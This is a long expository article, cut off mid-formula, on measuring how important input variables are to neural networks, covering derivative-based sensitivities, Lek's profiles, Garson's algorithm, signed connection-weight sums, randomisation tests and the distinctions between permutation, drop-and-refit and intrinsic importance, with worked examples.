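# Measuring how important an input variable is to a neural network: from early sensitivity measures to whole classes of models

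## What it means for an input variable to be important

Measures of variable importance quantify how much each input matters to a predictive model. For example, a hospital might predict the length of a patient's stay from age, blood pressure and forty laboratory values. A measure of importance gives each input a score, which can be used to rank them. Statisticians mostly call an input variable a covariate or a predictor, and machine-learning researchers call it a feature.

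People want such scores for different reasons. The hospital may want to stop paying for a laboratory test that adds nothing to the prediction. An auditor may want to know whether a model of criminal risk depends on race. Scientists often care little about the model and treat it as a stand-in for the process they study. In a linear regression, each variable has one coefficient, which is a starting point for judging its importance. A neural network has no such number for each variable, so researchers have proposed many measures since about 1990.

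The measures often disagree, in large part because they quantify different things, and users have little guidance in choosing among them. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which practitioners from industry and science had to pick a method for interpreting a model. Most relied on superficial signs, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched what they already believed.

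### The network, its weights and its loss

The basic network has three layers. The input layer holds the variables $x_1, \dots, x_p$. Each unit in the hidden layer multiplies every input by a number of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve $\sigma$. The output unit then takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' values:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_k v_k\,\sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}x_j\Big).$$

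Here $w_{kj}$ and $v_k$ are the connection weights. The input $x_j$ has a separate weight $w_{kj}$ for each hidden unit $k$, and because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, its effect on each unit's output depends on the other inputs. No single weight can therefore describe the effect of $x_j$ the way a regression coefficient does.

Training sets the network's weights, starting from random values. A computer runs the network on cases with known answers, scores how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score, repeating this many thousands of times. The score is called the loss, or the error function in Warren Sarle's Usenet FAQ on neural networks. For a numerical outcome, it is usually the squared loss, the average of $(y - f(x))^2$, where $y$ is the target value and $f(x)$ is the network's output. Theoretical work uses the expected loss, which is the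 average over the whole population from which the cases come. In practice, analysts estimate it on cases not used in training.

### A small example

Take two variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The outcome is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of both variables. Suppose that a network has learned the function $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ exactly. Two hidden units are enough if $\sigma$ is the rectifier, the curve that leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. One unit has a weight of 1 on each input and a weight of 1 to the output. The other has $-1$ in all three places.

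The network's errors are then just the noise, so its squared loss is 1, and no model can do better. A model that ignored both variables and always predicted the average of $Y$ would have a loss of 4.8.

$X_1$ and $X_2$ play identical roles, so any sensible measure ranks them equally, and only the size of the score is in doubt. Yet the main measures proposed since 1990 give $X_1$ different scores for the same network and the same data. Some of these differences are only a matter of units. The more interesting ones arise because the two variables have a correlation of 0.9, so most of the information $X_1$ provides about $Y$ is also available from $X_2$.

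### Four questions under one name

The first kind of importance is how much the output changes when the input changes. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define each kind of importance by stating when it is zero. This kind is zero when some function $g$ of the other inputs equals $f$ everywhere. It depends only on the function $f$, not on the true outcomes or the distribution of the data, so a strong response to a variable may be a mistake. The output may also be flat in blood pressure for one patient and steep for the next, so a zero response at a single point does not show that the network ignores the variable.

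Importance can also be measured by how much a fixed model's loss rises when the information in one input is destroyed, which takes the outcomes into account. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer the term "model reliance" for this, to make clear that the number describes a prediction model. A counterexample from Ewald and colleagues shows why this caution is justified. Let $X_1$ and $Y$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, and let the model be $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. On real data the two terms cancel, so the model always outputs 0, which is the best possible prediction and has a squared-error loss of 1. If $X_1$ is replaced by independent draws from its own distribution, the terms no longer cancel and the loss rises to 3. The model therefore relies on $X_1$, even though $X_1$ carries no information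 about $Y$.

A third approach is to remove the variable from the data and train again. The new model can compensate by using whatever information the remaining inputs share with the missing one. The rise in loss from the old model to the new one is the drop-and-refit importance, which Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance. They point out that it compares two models and so does not measure how much either of them relies on the variable. Raskutti and colleagues give an example with redundant inputs, in which $X_2$ equals $X_1$ and the model $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ predicts $Y$ perfectly. The model depends on both inputs, so scrambling either would spoil its predictions, but a new model trained without one of them could predict $Y$ just as well.

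The same authors simulated ten artificial processes with 18 variables each, including a noisier version of the small example. In that process, six of the variables formed three highly correlated pairs, and both members of a pair contributed equally to the outcome, much as $X_1$ and $X_2$ do in the small example. Permutation importance, which scrambles an input of a fixed model, was high for both members of each pair. Drop-and-refit importance was so low for all six that, with 500 cases, they were hard to distinguish from the twelve variables of pure noise. An analyst who relied only on drop-and-refit importance might have discarded every useful input.

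Disagreements are milder on real data. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 variables over 731 days. It explained 90% of the variance on test data. Permutation and drop-and-refit both ranked temperature, season, humidity and days since the start of 2011 among the top six variables, but in different orders.

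The remaining question concerns the process that produced the data: how much does the variable matter there, whatever any particular model does with it? Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, call this intrinsic importance. Let $V(f)$ be the predictive accuracy of a function $f$ in the population, for example the share of variance that it explains. Let $f_0$ be the best of all functions of all the variables, and $f_{0,-j}$ the best of all functions that ignore variable $j$. The intrinsic importance of variable $j$ is

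$$\psi_j = V(f_0) - V(f_{0,-j}).$$

Since $f_0$ is unknown, analysts must estimate it, and flexible learning methods are only tools for doing so. Importance is defined this way because a variable with great predictive value can look unimportant if one particular fitted model makes little use of it.

This is drop-and-refit importance with a perfect learner and unlimited data, and an imperfect learner can give a very different value. In another counterexample from Raskutti and colleagues, $X_1$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, $X_2$ is its square, and $Y$ equals $X_2$. With only linear models, $X_2$ is indispensable, because no straight line in $X_1$ can follow a parabola. But a learner that could fit curves would lose no accuracy without $X_2$, because $X_1$ determines $Y$. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) reports simulations that compare intrinsic importance with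 a measure of how the fitted learner used $X_1$. The two were about the same size when the learner matched the true process, with estimates of the intrinsic importance averaging 0.072. They could differ materially when the learner was a poor match.

Even "matters in the process" has more than one meaning. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has measured several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor may ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease, or which ones add information once all the others are known. A near-copy of a useful biomarker is associated with the disease but adds little or nothing once the original is known. A variable can also have no association with the outcome by itself and still add information when combined with another. For example, if $Y$ is 1 exactly when two independent fair coin flips differ, neither flip alone helps predict $Y$, but the two together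 determine it. No single score can therefore answer both of the doctor's questions. The small example is closer to the near-copy case, because $X_1$ alone predicts $Y$ well but adds only a little once $X_2$ is known.

A variable's importance also depends on the choice of loss. Expected squared loss is lowest when a model predicts the average of $Y$ for given inputs, so a variable that changes only how widely $Y$ scatters around that average counts as unimportant.

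Raskutti and colleagues conclude that analysts should not swap methods or benchmark them against one another unless they target the same notion of importance. That seems right, and it counts against any study that calls one measure the most accurate without saying what it is supposed to measure.

### Why none of these is a causal effect

A causal effect is the change in an outcome that would follow if someone intervened and set a variable to a new value. Scrambling an input is a kind of intervention, and Fisher and colleagues draw this parallel, but it changes only the data fed to a model, not a patient's actual blood pressure.

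Importance scores can understate or overstate the effect of changing a variable in the world. Suppose that $X$ sets the value of $M$, and $M$ alone sets $Y$. A model that has $M$ gains nothing from $X$, so $X$ has an intrinsic importance of zero, although changing $X$ in the world would change $Y$. If instead some unmeasured condition drives both $X$ and $Y$, then $X$ can predict $Y$ very well and score high on all four counts, even though forcing $X$ up or down would not change $Y$.

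If a researcher assigns the values of $X$ at random, then $X$ is associated with $Y$ exactly when it affects the distribution of $Y$, as Raskutti and colleagues prove under standard conditions. But most data sets on which people compute importance are observational, and interpreting importance causally then requires assumptions that can't be checked with any importance score.

### What each kind of measure requires

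The measures also differ in how much access to the model they need. Those based on connection weights require access to the weights, so they don't apply to models without them. Derivatives, which give the rate at which the output changes with an input, require a differentiable model. They aren't useful for a decision tree because its output is constant except where it jumps, which makes the derivative zero almost everywhere. Methods that add noise to an input or permute its values across cases require only running the model on chosen inputs and reading its outputs, plus the true outcomes if the measure uses a loss.

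A measure is model-agnostic if it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. It can be applied equally well to a neural network, a random forest or a program whose code is secret. The distinction is not completely sharp, since anyone can approximate the derivative of a smooth model by running it on two nearby inputs. A model-agnostic measure can still depend on the model. Permutation importance, for example, can be computed for any model, but the result describes only that model, whereas the intrinsic importance of Williamson and colleagues does not refer to a fitted model at all.

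Drop-and-refit importance is hard to place on this scale. It can be measured without looking inside the network, but it requires the training data and the training procedure, which an outsider with access to a finished model usually lacks. It also takes a lot of computation, because every variable needs its own training run. Romero and Sopena (2008), in *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied this computation in networks of the kind described above, where the aim was to discard useless inputs one at a time. Retraining the network with each input temporarily removed took more computation but gave significantly better results. Romero and Sopena remarked that hardly anyone retrained this way in practice.

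### The same data, another model

Even after an analyst settles on one question and one measure, a second difficulty remains, because another model may predict almost as well while using $X_1$ far less. In the small example, suppose a second network has learned $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$. Its errors differ from those of the first network by half the difference between $X_1$ and $X_2$. With a correlation of 0.9, that difference has a variance of only 0.2, so the squared loss rises from 1 to 1.05. On a modest sample, an analyst could easily fail to tell which network is better, even though the first weights the two inputs equally and the second gives $X_1$ a third of the weight it gives $X_2$.

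Ordinary training does not prevent this. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) notes that the same method applied to the same data set can give different importances depending on the model, and proposes computing importance directly from the data. Fisher and colleagues instead measure importance across the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a chosen class that predicts about as well as a benchmark. In their account, two analysts with equally accurate models may be relying on entirely different variables, and neither can discover this by examining only their own model.

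## 1990 to 1996: how strongly the output responds to each input

Around 1990, neural networks competed with expert systems, which are programs that reach conclusions by applying if-then rules. A user who doubts an expert system's conclusion can ask which rules led to it. In 1991, Klimasauskas pointed out in *Neural Nets Tell Why* that users can't get such an explanation from a network, because it stores what it has learned as numerical weights. This was a practical problem for lenders, who must explain a refusal in terms of the applicant's data, as Levey noted in *Neural network having expert system functionality*, a patent on adding explanations to networks. Levey added that the problem is mild for a network without hidden units, because each weight gives the size and direction of one input's effect. However, such a network can learn only linear relationships.

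### Nudging the inputs

Klimasauskas's remedy was to treat the trained network as something to experiment on. Take one case, such as a loan applicant. Add a small amount $\delta$ to one input and run the network, then subtract $\delta$ from the original value and run it again. Divide the difference between the two outputs by the total change in the input:

$$\frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_j+\delta,\dots,x_p)-f(x_1,\dots,x_j-\delta,\dots,x_p)}{2\delta}.$$

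Repeating this for every input gives a table of sensitivities for that case. In his example, the network outputs 0.30 for an applicant, and any output below 0.5 means refusal.

| Change in the application | New output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 10% | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Income down 10% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Expenses up 10% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Expenses down 10% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Owns instead of rents | 0.31 | +0.01 |

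The formula gives a sensitivity of 0.0225 per percentage point of income and −0.0075 per point of expenses, so income matters three times as much. Klimasauskas concluded that low income was the main reason for the refusal and high expenses possibly a secondary one. The table also shows that a 10% raise moves the output twice as far as a 10% pay cut, a difference that is lost in the averaged figure.

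He warned that these numbers hold only for the current inputs. For another applicant, whether they rent or own might matter most. The method therefore explains one decision and does not rank the variables for the whole network.

### The exact slope

As the nudge shrinks, the ratio approaches the partial derivative of the output with respect to $x_j$, which anyone with access to the weights can calculate exactly. In the one-hidden-layer network, let $z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}x_j$ be the sum that enters hidden unit $k$. Raising $x_j$ by a tiny amount $h$ raises $z_k$ by $w_{kj}h$. The value of the hidden unit then changes by $\sigma'(z_k)\,w_{kj}h$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the unit's curve, and this changes the output by $v_k\,\sigma'(z_k)\,w_{kj}h$. Adding up the hidden units and dividing by $h$ gives

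$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=\sum_k v_k\,\sigma'(z_k)\,w_{kj}.$$

Each term corresponds to one path from the input to the output. The weights are the same for every case, but the slopes $\sigma'(z_k)$ depend on all the inputs, so the derivative differs from case to case. If the output unit also has a nonlinear activation function, as it usually does in a classifier, the whole sum is multiplied by the slope of that function.

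In the small example, the first hidden unit's weights are all 1 and the second's are all $-1$. When $x_1+x_2$ is positive, only the first unit is active, and the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1\times1\times1=1$. When the sum is negative, only the second is active, and the derivative is $(-1)\times1\times(-1)=1$. The same holds for $x_2$, so both derivatives are 1 for every case. The calculation uses neither the correlation of 0.9 between the inputs nor the outcome $Y$.

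Paul Werbos, who pioneered the standard algorithm for training networks, recommended exact derivatives over nudging because they are more accurate and easier to compute. A network's derivatives can also be close to the slopes of the process it models. When Sherif Hashem trained a network to follow the curve $\sin(4x)$, its derivatives closely matched the curve's.

### From single cases to a ranking

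To rank inputs for a whole network, researchers had to combine many local derivatives into one number. In *AFIT neural network research* (1990), Rogers, Ruck and colleagues at the US Air Force Institute of Technology reported an early way to find how important each input is to a classifier. Ruck's measure, called saliency, sums the absolute values of the derivatives over all outputs and a large set of artificial cases.

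Ruck built the artificial cases from the real training cases. For each training case, he moved one input at a time through evenly spaced values across its range and left the other inputs unchanged. With 200 training cases, eight inputs and ten values per input, this produces 16,000 artificial cases. Ideally they would cover every combination of input values, but that would take 100 million. He found that the resulting rankings resembled those based on the probability of misclassification.

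Guo and Uhrig used a simpler average to study which measurements at a nuclear power plant most affected its heat rate, a measure of efficiency. They averaged the absolute derivatives over the known cases only. They then trained a second network to predict the most influential measurement from the others, and analyzed that network in the same way to find out what affected that measurement.

Networks with several outputs need a table of derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. Zurada (1993), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used these sensitivity matrices to look for inputs that could be deleted. One of the project's networks predicted five electrical properties of a transistor from six earlier measurements, so each of its 40 training cases has a five-by-six matrix. One way to merge the matrices is to square each entry,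 add the squares over the cases and take the square root. Inputs with small entries in the merged matrix are candidates for removal, since a smaller network might predict the outputs equally well.

Squared derivatives also underlie the method that ecologists later knew as PaD, for "partial derivatives". For input $j$ and $N$ cases, it computes

$$\mathrm{SSD}_j=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x^{(n)}\big)\right)^2,$$

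and ranks the inputs by this sum, often as a percentage of the total. In the small example, each input gets 50%. The second network, $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$, which predicts almost as well, has derivatives of 0.5 and 1.5, whose squares are 0.25 and 2.25, so $X_1$ gets 10% and $X_2$ gets 90%. With absolute values in place of squares, the shares would be 25% and 75%.

The paper usually cited for PaD, *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability* (1995), summed the squared derivatives over all inputs and used the total to choose between networks, rather than to measure the importance of each input. Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek reasoned that a network that has fitted the noise in its training data will react too strongly to small changes in its inputs. To test this, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights on each of four tasks: a sine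 curve and a bell curve, each with and without noise. The correlation between the total and the error on held-out data was 0.87 for the noisy sine curve and 0.69 for the noisy bell curve, but only 0.09 and 0.39 without noise. An index that also included second derivatives did better, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.96.

All four tasks had a single input, so the experiments could not test whether the sum of squared derivatives ranks inputs correctly. But they give some reason for caution about ranking inputs with it. If a large sum can result from fitting noise, an input may score highly because the network has learned something false about it.

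### Lek's profile method

A derivative describes the response to a small change. In *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks* (1996), Lek, Belaud and colleagues wanted to see the response over an input's whole range. They counted trout in 232 short stretches of 13 rivers in the French Pyrenees and trained a network with eight hidden units to predict trout density from eight variables, including elevation, depth, water speed and the area of shelter. The network explained 88% of the variance.

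Their procedure varies one variable at a time across 12 evenly spaced values between its lowest and highest values in the data. The other seven variables are held fixed, and the authors found that the values at which they were fixed affected the results. They therefore ran the network at each of the 12 values with all seven at their minimum, then repeated this with all seven at their first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum. This gives five curves, and the profile is the median of the five outputs at each of the 12 values. Each variable takes 60 runs of the network, so all eight take 480, with no retraining.

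The height of the profile indicates how much the variable matters, and its shape shows how the output changes with the variable. Elevation and the speed of the water near the bottom had the largest and most complicated profiles. Predicted density was highest at elevations between 600 and 1,000 metres, fell steeply up to 1,300 metres and then stayed level up to 1,900. Shelter raised the predicted density until it covered about 2% of the area, after which more shelter made little difference. Depth had the weakest effect. A ranking by average slope would not have shown the plateau and the peak, which a river manager would most want to know about.

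Lek and colleagues judged the method by comparing its curves with what biologists knew from the field, and the two mostly agreed. The 2% threshold for shelter, for example, matched an earlier statistical analysis. But that analysis came from a thesis by one of the authors on trout in the same mountains, so it is weaker support than an independent survey would have been. The level stretch above 1,300 metres was unexpected, since the climate gets harsher with height. The authors called it paradoxical, and they could not determine from the method whether it was a fact about trout or a quirk of the fitted network.

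### Units, flat regions and cancelling slopes

Derivatives depend on the units of measurement. If a hospital records age in months instead of years, the derivative with respect to age is a twelfth as large, although every prediction stays the same. Comparing raw derivatives across inputs is therefore meaningless unless the inputs share a scale. Klimasauskas recommended varying the raw data by a percentage, because networks often receive transformed inputs, and equal changes to those may correspond to very unequal changes in the world. Another common remedy is to multiply each derivative by the standard deviation of its input. The score then depends on who is in the sample, so age will look less important in a hospital whose patients are all between 60 and 70. A small change to a yes-or-no input such as home ownership has no real meaning, so it is better to compare the outputs for the two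 possible values.

A harder problem is that a variable can decide the outcome and still have a slope near zero almost everywhere. Consider a classifier with one input between 0 and 1 and the output

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-0.5)}}.$$

The output depends only on $x$ and is close to 0 for low values and close to 1 for high values. Its derivative is 5 at $x=0.5$ but only 0.007 at $x=0.9$, where the curve has flattened out. Researchers call this flattening saturation. Klimasauskas saw it in his demonstration network, whose output responded to its inputs only near the borders between classes. He suggested increasing the nudge until the output changed noticeably, and treating the size needed as a rough sign of how secure the decision was.

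Averaging over many cases does not remove the difficulty. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared derivative of this classifier is about 3.3. If further training replaces the 20 in the formula by 200, the border becomes ten times as sharp and the average rises to about 33, though the classifier still puts every case in the same class. The average absolute derivative stays near 1, because it measures the total rise of the curve, however steep. This is a reason to prefer absolute values to squares for classifiers, as long as enough points fall near the border to capture the rise.

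Slopes with opposite signs can also cancel when averaged. If $f(x)=x_1x_2$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is positive for some cases and negative for others. With both variables centred on zero, the average slope is zero for each input, even though together they determine the output completely. Averaging squared or absolute slopes avoids the cancellation but discards the direction of the effect. Lek's profile also fails on this function if the five levels of $x_2$ lie symmetrically around zero. The five curves are then straight lines with different slopes, and their median is flat. Plotting the five curves separately would show the interaction.

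### Combinations that never occur

The profile method gives the network made-up combinations of input values, and Lek and colleagues did not know whether to trust the network's output for combinations that were absent from the training data. Some of those combinations are physically impossible. For example, one of their eight variables, the Froude number, is the average speed of the water divided by the square root of the product of its depth and the acceleration of gravity. In a real stream, the depth cannot change while both the speed and the Froude number stay the same.

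The small example shows how far such points can lie from the data. Suppose the variables are normally distributed and both range from $-3$ to 3 in the sample. The profile for $X_1$ then includes the point where $x_1=-3$ and $x_2=3$. The difference between the two variables has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so at this point it is more than thirteen standard deviations from its mean. The point does not distort the profile here, because the true function is linear and the network has learned it exactly. But a network that fits a flexible curve could give any output there without increasing its training loss.

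Evaluating derivatives only at real cases, as PaD does, avoids these distant points but not the underlying problem, because a derivative still describes a change in one input while the others stay fixed. If $X_2$ were an exact copy of $X_1$, every function of the form

$$f(x)=(1+a)x_1+(1-a)x_2$$

would give identical predictions on real data, since the terms in $a$ cancel. The derivatives are $1+a$ and $1-a$. With $a=0$ they are equal, and with $a=10$ they are 11 and $-9$, and no amount of data could favour one network over the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the data do push back, but gently: the extra loss is $0.2a^2$, which is 0.05 for the second network in the small example. For strongly correlated inputs, then, a derivative can reflect the accidents of training as much as anything in the data. It remains a correct description of the network at hand, which may be all that an applicant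 who has been refused a loan needs.

### Later uses of the derivative

One response to saturation was to follow the slope along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which compares a case $x$ with a chosen baseline $x'$. The score for input $j$ is

$$(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt,$$

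and the scores of all the inputs add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. For the steep classifier at $x=0.9$ with a baseline of 0, the score is almost 1, although the slope at 0.9 is close to zero. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, however. With a baseline of 0.8, which lies on the same side of the border, the score is only about 0.002. Like Klimasauskas's table, it explains a single case.

Other work addressed how to set the cutoff below which an input counts as useless. Even a worthless input gets a positive score from squared or absolute derivatives, because training never reduces its effect on the output to exactly zero. Belue and Bauer added an input of pure noise to the data and trained the network many times from different starting weights. They kept only the real inputs whose average saliency was clearly above that of the noise. The noise is a sensible benchmark, but the method requires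 repeated training and its results depend on the kind of noise.

Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, replaced the artificial input with a formal test. Let $f_0(x)$ be the true average of $Y$ for given inputs. Their null hypothesis is that

$$\lambda_j=\int\left(\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x_j}(x)\right)^2 d\mu(x)=0,$$

where $\mu$ sets how much weight each region of the input space receives. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, the natural estimate of $\lambda_j$ is the PaD sum for a fitted network divided by the number of cases. Because the estimate is positive even when $\lambda_j$ is zero, the test needs to know how large it tends to be by chance. Horel and Giesecke derived this for networks with one hidden layer that grow with the sample, and found that the limit is a mixture of chi-square distributions. They tried the test on simulated data and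 on house prices.

Their test concerns the process that produced the data rather than the fitted network. In the small example, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 1, whichever of the two networks an analyst has trained. The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and under technical conditions on the network, and strongly correlated inputs make the slopes hard to estimate. A small p-value also does not show that an input is important, because with enough data the test can detect a slope too small to matter for any prediction.

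## 1991 to 2002: importance read from the connection weights

Measures based on derivatives have to be evaluated at particular cases. In the 1990s, other researchers scored inputs from the network's weights alone, without running it on any data. The idea came from regression, where each variable has a coefficient. An input to a network with hidden units has many weights, but *Variable importance in neural networks* (Marcus Beck, on the blog R is my friend, 2013) called them "partially analogous" to coefficients, because training should leave an irrelevant input with little influence on the output.

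The simplest way to use the weights is to look at them. In 1999, Özesmi and Özesmi described the neural interpretation diagram, in which each connection is a line whose thickness shows the size of the weight and whose colour shows its sign. Beck found these diagrams useless for all but the simplest models, partly because an input's influence can change sign as it passes through the hidden layer.

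### Garson's shares

In 1991, Garson published a procedure in the magazine *AI Expert* that reduces the weights to one percentage per input, and Goh popularised it in 1995. It considers every path from an input through a hidden unit to the output. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, give the steps. First, multiply the two weights along each path, $w_{kj}$ into the hidden unit and $v_k$ out of it, and drop the sign. Then divide each product by the total for its hidden unit, which gives input $j$ a share of that unit:

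$$r_{kj}=\frac{|w_{kj}v_k|}{\sum_i|w_{ki}v_k|}.$$

Finally, add up each input's shares over the hidden units and divide by the total for all inputs:

$$G_j=\frac{\sum_k r_{kj}}{\sum_i\sum_k r_{ki}}.$$

Take a network with two inputs and two linear hidden units, A and B, which pass on their weighted sums unchanged. Input 1 has a weight of 2 to each unit. Input 2 has a weight of 1 to A and 0 to B. The output weights are 1 for A and −1 for B.

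| | Product through A | Product through B | Share of A | Share of B | Garson's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | −2 | 2/3 | 1 | 83% |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 17% |

The output of this network is

$$(2x_1+x_2)-2x_1=x_2.$$

Input 1 therefore has no effect on the output, yet Garson's algorithm gives it five times the score of input 2. The error occurs because the algorithm ignores the signs of the weights. Input 1 raises the output through A and lowers it by the same amount through B, but the algorithm adds the sizes of the two effects instead of letting them cancel.

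The formula has another odd property. The output weight $v_k$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of $r_{kj}$, so it cancels, and $G_j$ is just the average of the input's shares over the hidden units. A unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, give a different formula for Garson's measure, which divides by the input weights only:

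$$G_j=\frac{\sum_k|v_k|\,\dfrac{|w_{kj}|}{\sum_i|w_{ki}|}}{\sum_k|v_k|}.$$

This is a weighted average of the same shares, in which units with larger output weights count for more. The two formulas agree in the table because both output weights have size 1. In general they don't agree, so two analysts who both report "Garson's algorithm" may have computed different quantities.

### Keeping the signs

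The obvious remedy is to add up the products with their signs:

$$C_j=\sum_k v_kw_{kj}.$$

For the network in the table, this gives 0 for input 1 and 1 for input 2, which is correct. Olden and Jackson used this sum in 2002, and ecologists came to call it the connection weight method. Mak and Blanning describe an older measure by Yoon and colleagues that adds the same signed products and then scales them by a total over all inputs.

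If the hidden units are linear, $C_j$ equals the slope of the output with respect to $x_j$. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* uses this to read each input's contribution directly from the coefficients of a network with linear activation functions. In the small example with correlated inputs, however, the hidden units are rectifiers. The products for $X_1$ are $1\times1$ and $(-1)\times(-1)$, which sum to 2. The slope is only 1, because the sum counts both units but only one is active for any given case. $X_2$ also gets 2, so the ranking is still right. Garson's algorithm gives each input 50%.

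To compare the measures, Mak and Blanning asked 36 senior MBA students when a firm should introduce a new product, and trained a network with three hidden units to predict the decision from seven yes-or-no variables. Both signed measures, Yoon's and their own, ranked the cost of developing the market second, while Garson's ranked the firm's financial strength second. In this network, financial strength lowered the output through one hidden unit and raised it through another, the pattern that inflates Garson's score in the table. That may well explain the difference, though Mak and Blanning pointed instead to how the formulas are scaled. All three measures ranked the firm's position in its industry first, whereas logistic regression, discriminant analysis and a decision-tree method all ranked expected growth in demand first. Since nobody knew the true importance of the variables, the comparison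 can't show which method was right.

Simulated data avoid that problem. Using such data, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) reported in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* that the signed sum's rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. Garson's algorithm came last among the methods they tried.

### A test against shuffled outcomes

A sum of products has no natural threshold above which an input matters. Olden and Jackson therefore proposed a randomisation test, which Kingston and colleagues applied in a slightly modified form:

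1. Train the network on the real data and record $C_j$ for every input.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases, which destroys any relationship between inputs and outcome.
3. Train a network on the shuffled data and record its sums.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
5. Keep input $j$ if its real sum exceeds 95% of its sums from shuffled data.

Unlike the sum, the test requires the data and a lot of training. It also differs from permutation importance, which shuffles an input without changing the network.

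Kingston and colleagues tried the test on an artificial time series in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

$$x_t=0.3x_{t-1}-0.6x_{t-4}-0.5x_{t-9}+\text{noise}.$$

They gave a network the previous 15 values and five hidden units, then repeatedly removed whatever failed the test and retrained. Both training algorithms they tried left exactly the three correct inputs and no hidden units, which is the right structure for a linear process. One algorithm took four rounds and the other seven. The sums in the better of the two final networks were 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56, close to the true coefficients.

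The result is encouraging, but one round was not enough. After the first round with the faster algorithm, the network was down to two hidden units but still had all 12 useless inputs. This may be because shuffling the outcomes removes the effects of all inputs at once. The test then compares each sum with the values it would take if no input predicted the outcome. In the real network, however, useful inputs can change the weights that a useless input gets.

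The process was also linear, which is the easiest case for a signed sum. Beck's test of a signed version of Garson's algorithm has the same limitation. He simulated 10,000 cases with eight correlated inputs and a linear outcome, and the scores closely followed the true coefficients. Beck took this as proof that the method was reliable but acknowledged that a harder test would include curved relationships and interactions.

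### Where the signed sum fails

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units that use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1:

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1).$$

Both input weights are 1 and the output weights are 1 and −1, so the signed sum is $1-1=0$. But the output varies with $x$, falling from 1.52 at $x=0$ to about 0.04 at $x=3$ and $x=-3$. The two units have the same input weight but different constants, so they rise at different values of $x$ and their difference is a bump. The signed sum leaves out the constants, so it doesn't reflect this variation.

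This can reverse a ranking. Rename the input $x_1$ and add a third hidden unit, so that

$$f(x)=\tanh(x_1+1)-\tanh(x_1-1)+0.01\tanh(x_2).$$

The signed sums are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.01 for $x_2$, although $x_2$ can change the output by at most 0.02. The randomisation test would not help, since a sum of exactly zero will not stand out against the sums from shuffled data. Garson's algorithm does better here because it drops the signs. It gives $x_1$ 99.5% of the importance with Mak and Blanning's formula and 67% with Kingston and colleagues' formula, which counts the nearly irrelevant third unit as much as the others.

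Mak and Blanning had already identified what was missing in 1998. The exact derivative, which follows from the chain rule, includes the slope of each hidden unit's curve, but the measures of Garson and Yoon both leave it out. Mak and Blanning put it back by averaging it over the training cases:

$$\sum_k v_k\,\bar\sigma'_k\,w_{kj},\qquad \bar\sigma'_k=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\sigma'\big(z_k^{(n)}\big),$$

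where $z_k^{(n)}$ is the sum entering unit $k$ in case $n$. They then divided by the total size of these scores over all inputs. In the small example, each rectifier is active in half the cases, so its average slope is 0.5, and the score before division is 1, the true slope.

With a linear output unit, this score is the average derivative, so computing it requires data. As in any average of signed slopes, positive and negative values can cancel. If the values of $x_1$ lie symmetrically around zero, the two units that form the bump have the same average slope, and the score for $x_1$ is again 0. Averaging squared derivatives, as PaD does, would detect the bump.

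### Different weights, the same function

Warren Sarle of the software company SAS objected more generally that different weights can produce the same function, so a measure of the weights does not necessarily measure the function. Some changes to the weights affect neither the output nor any of the scores, such as swapping two hidden units, or reversing the signs of a tanh unit's constant and of all the weights into and out of it. Other changes alter the scores but not the output.

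In the network with two linear hidden units, replace both weights of input 1 by any positive number $c$. The output is still $x_2$, because $(cx_1+x_2)-cx_1=x_2$. Garson's score for input 1, however, is

$$\frac12\Big(\frac{c}{c+1}+1\Big),$$

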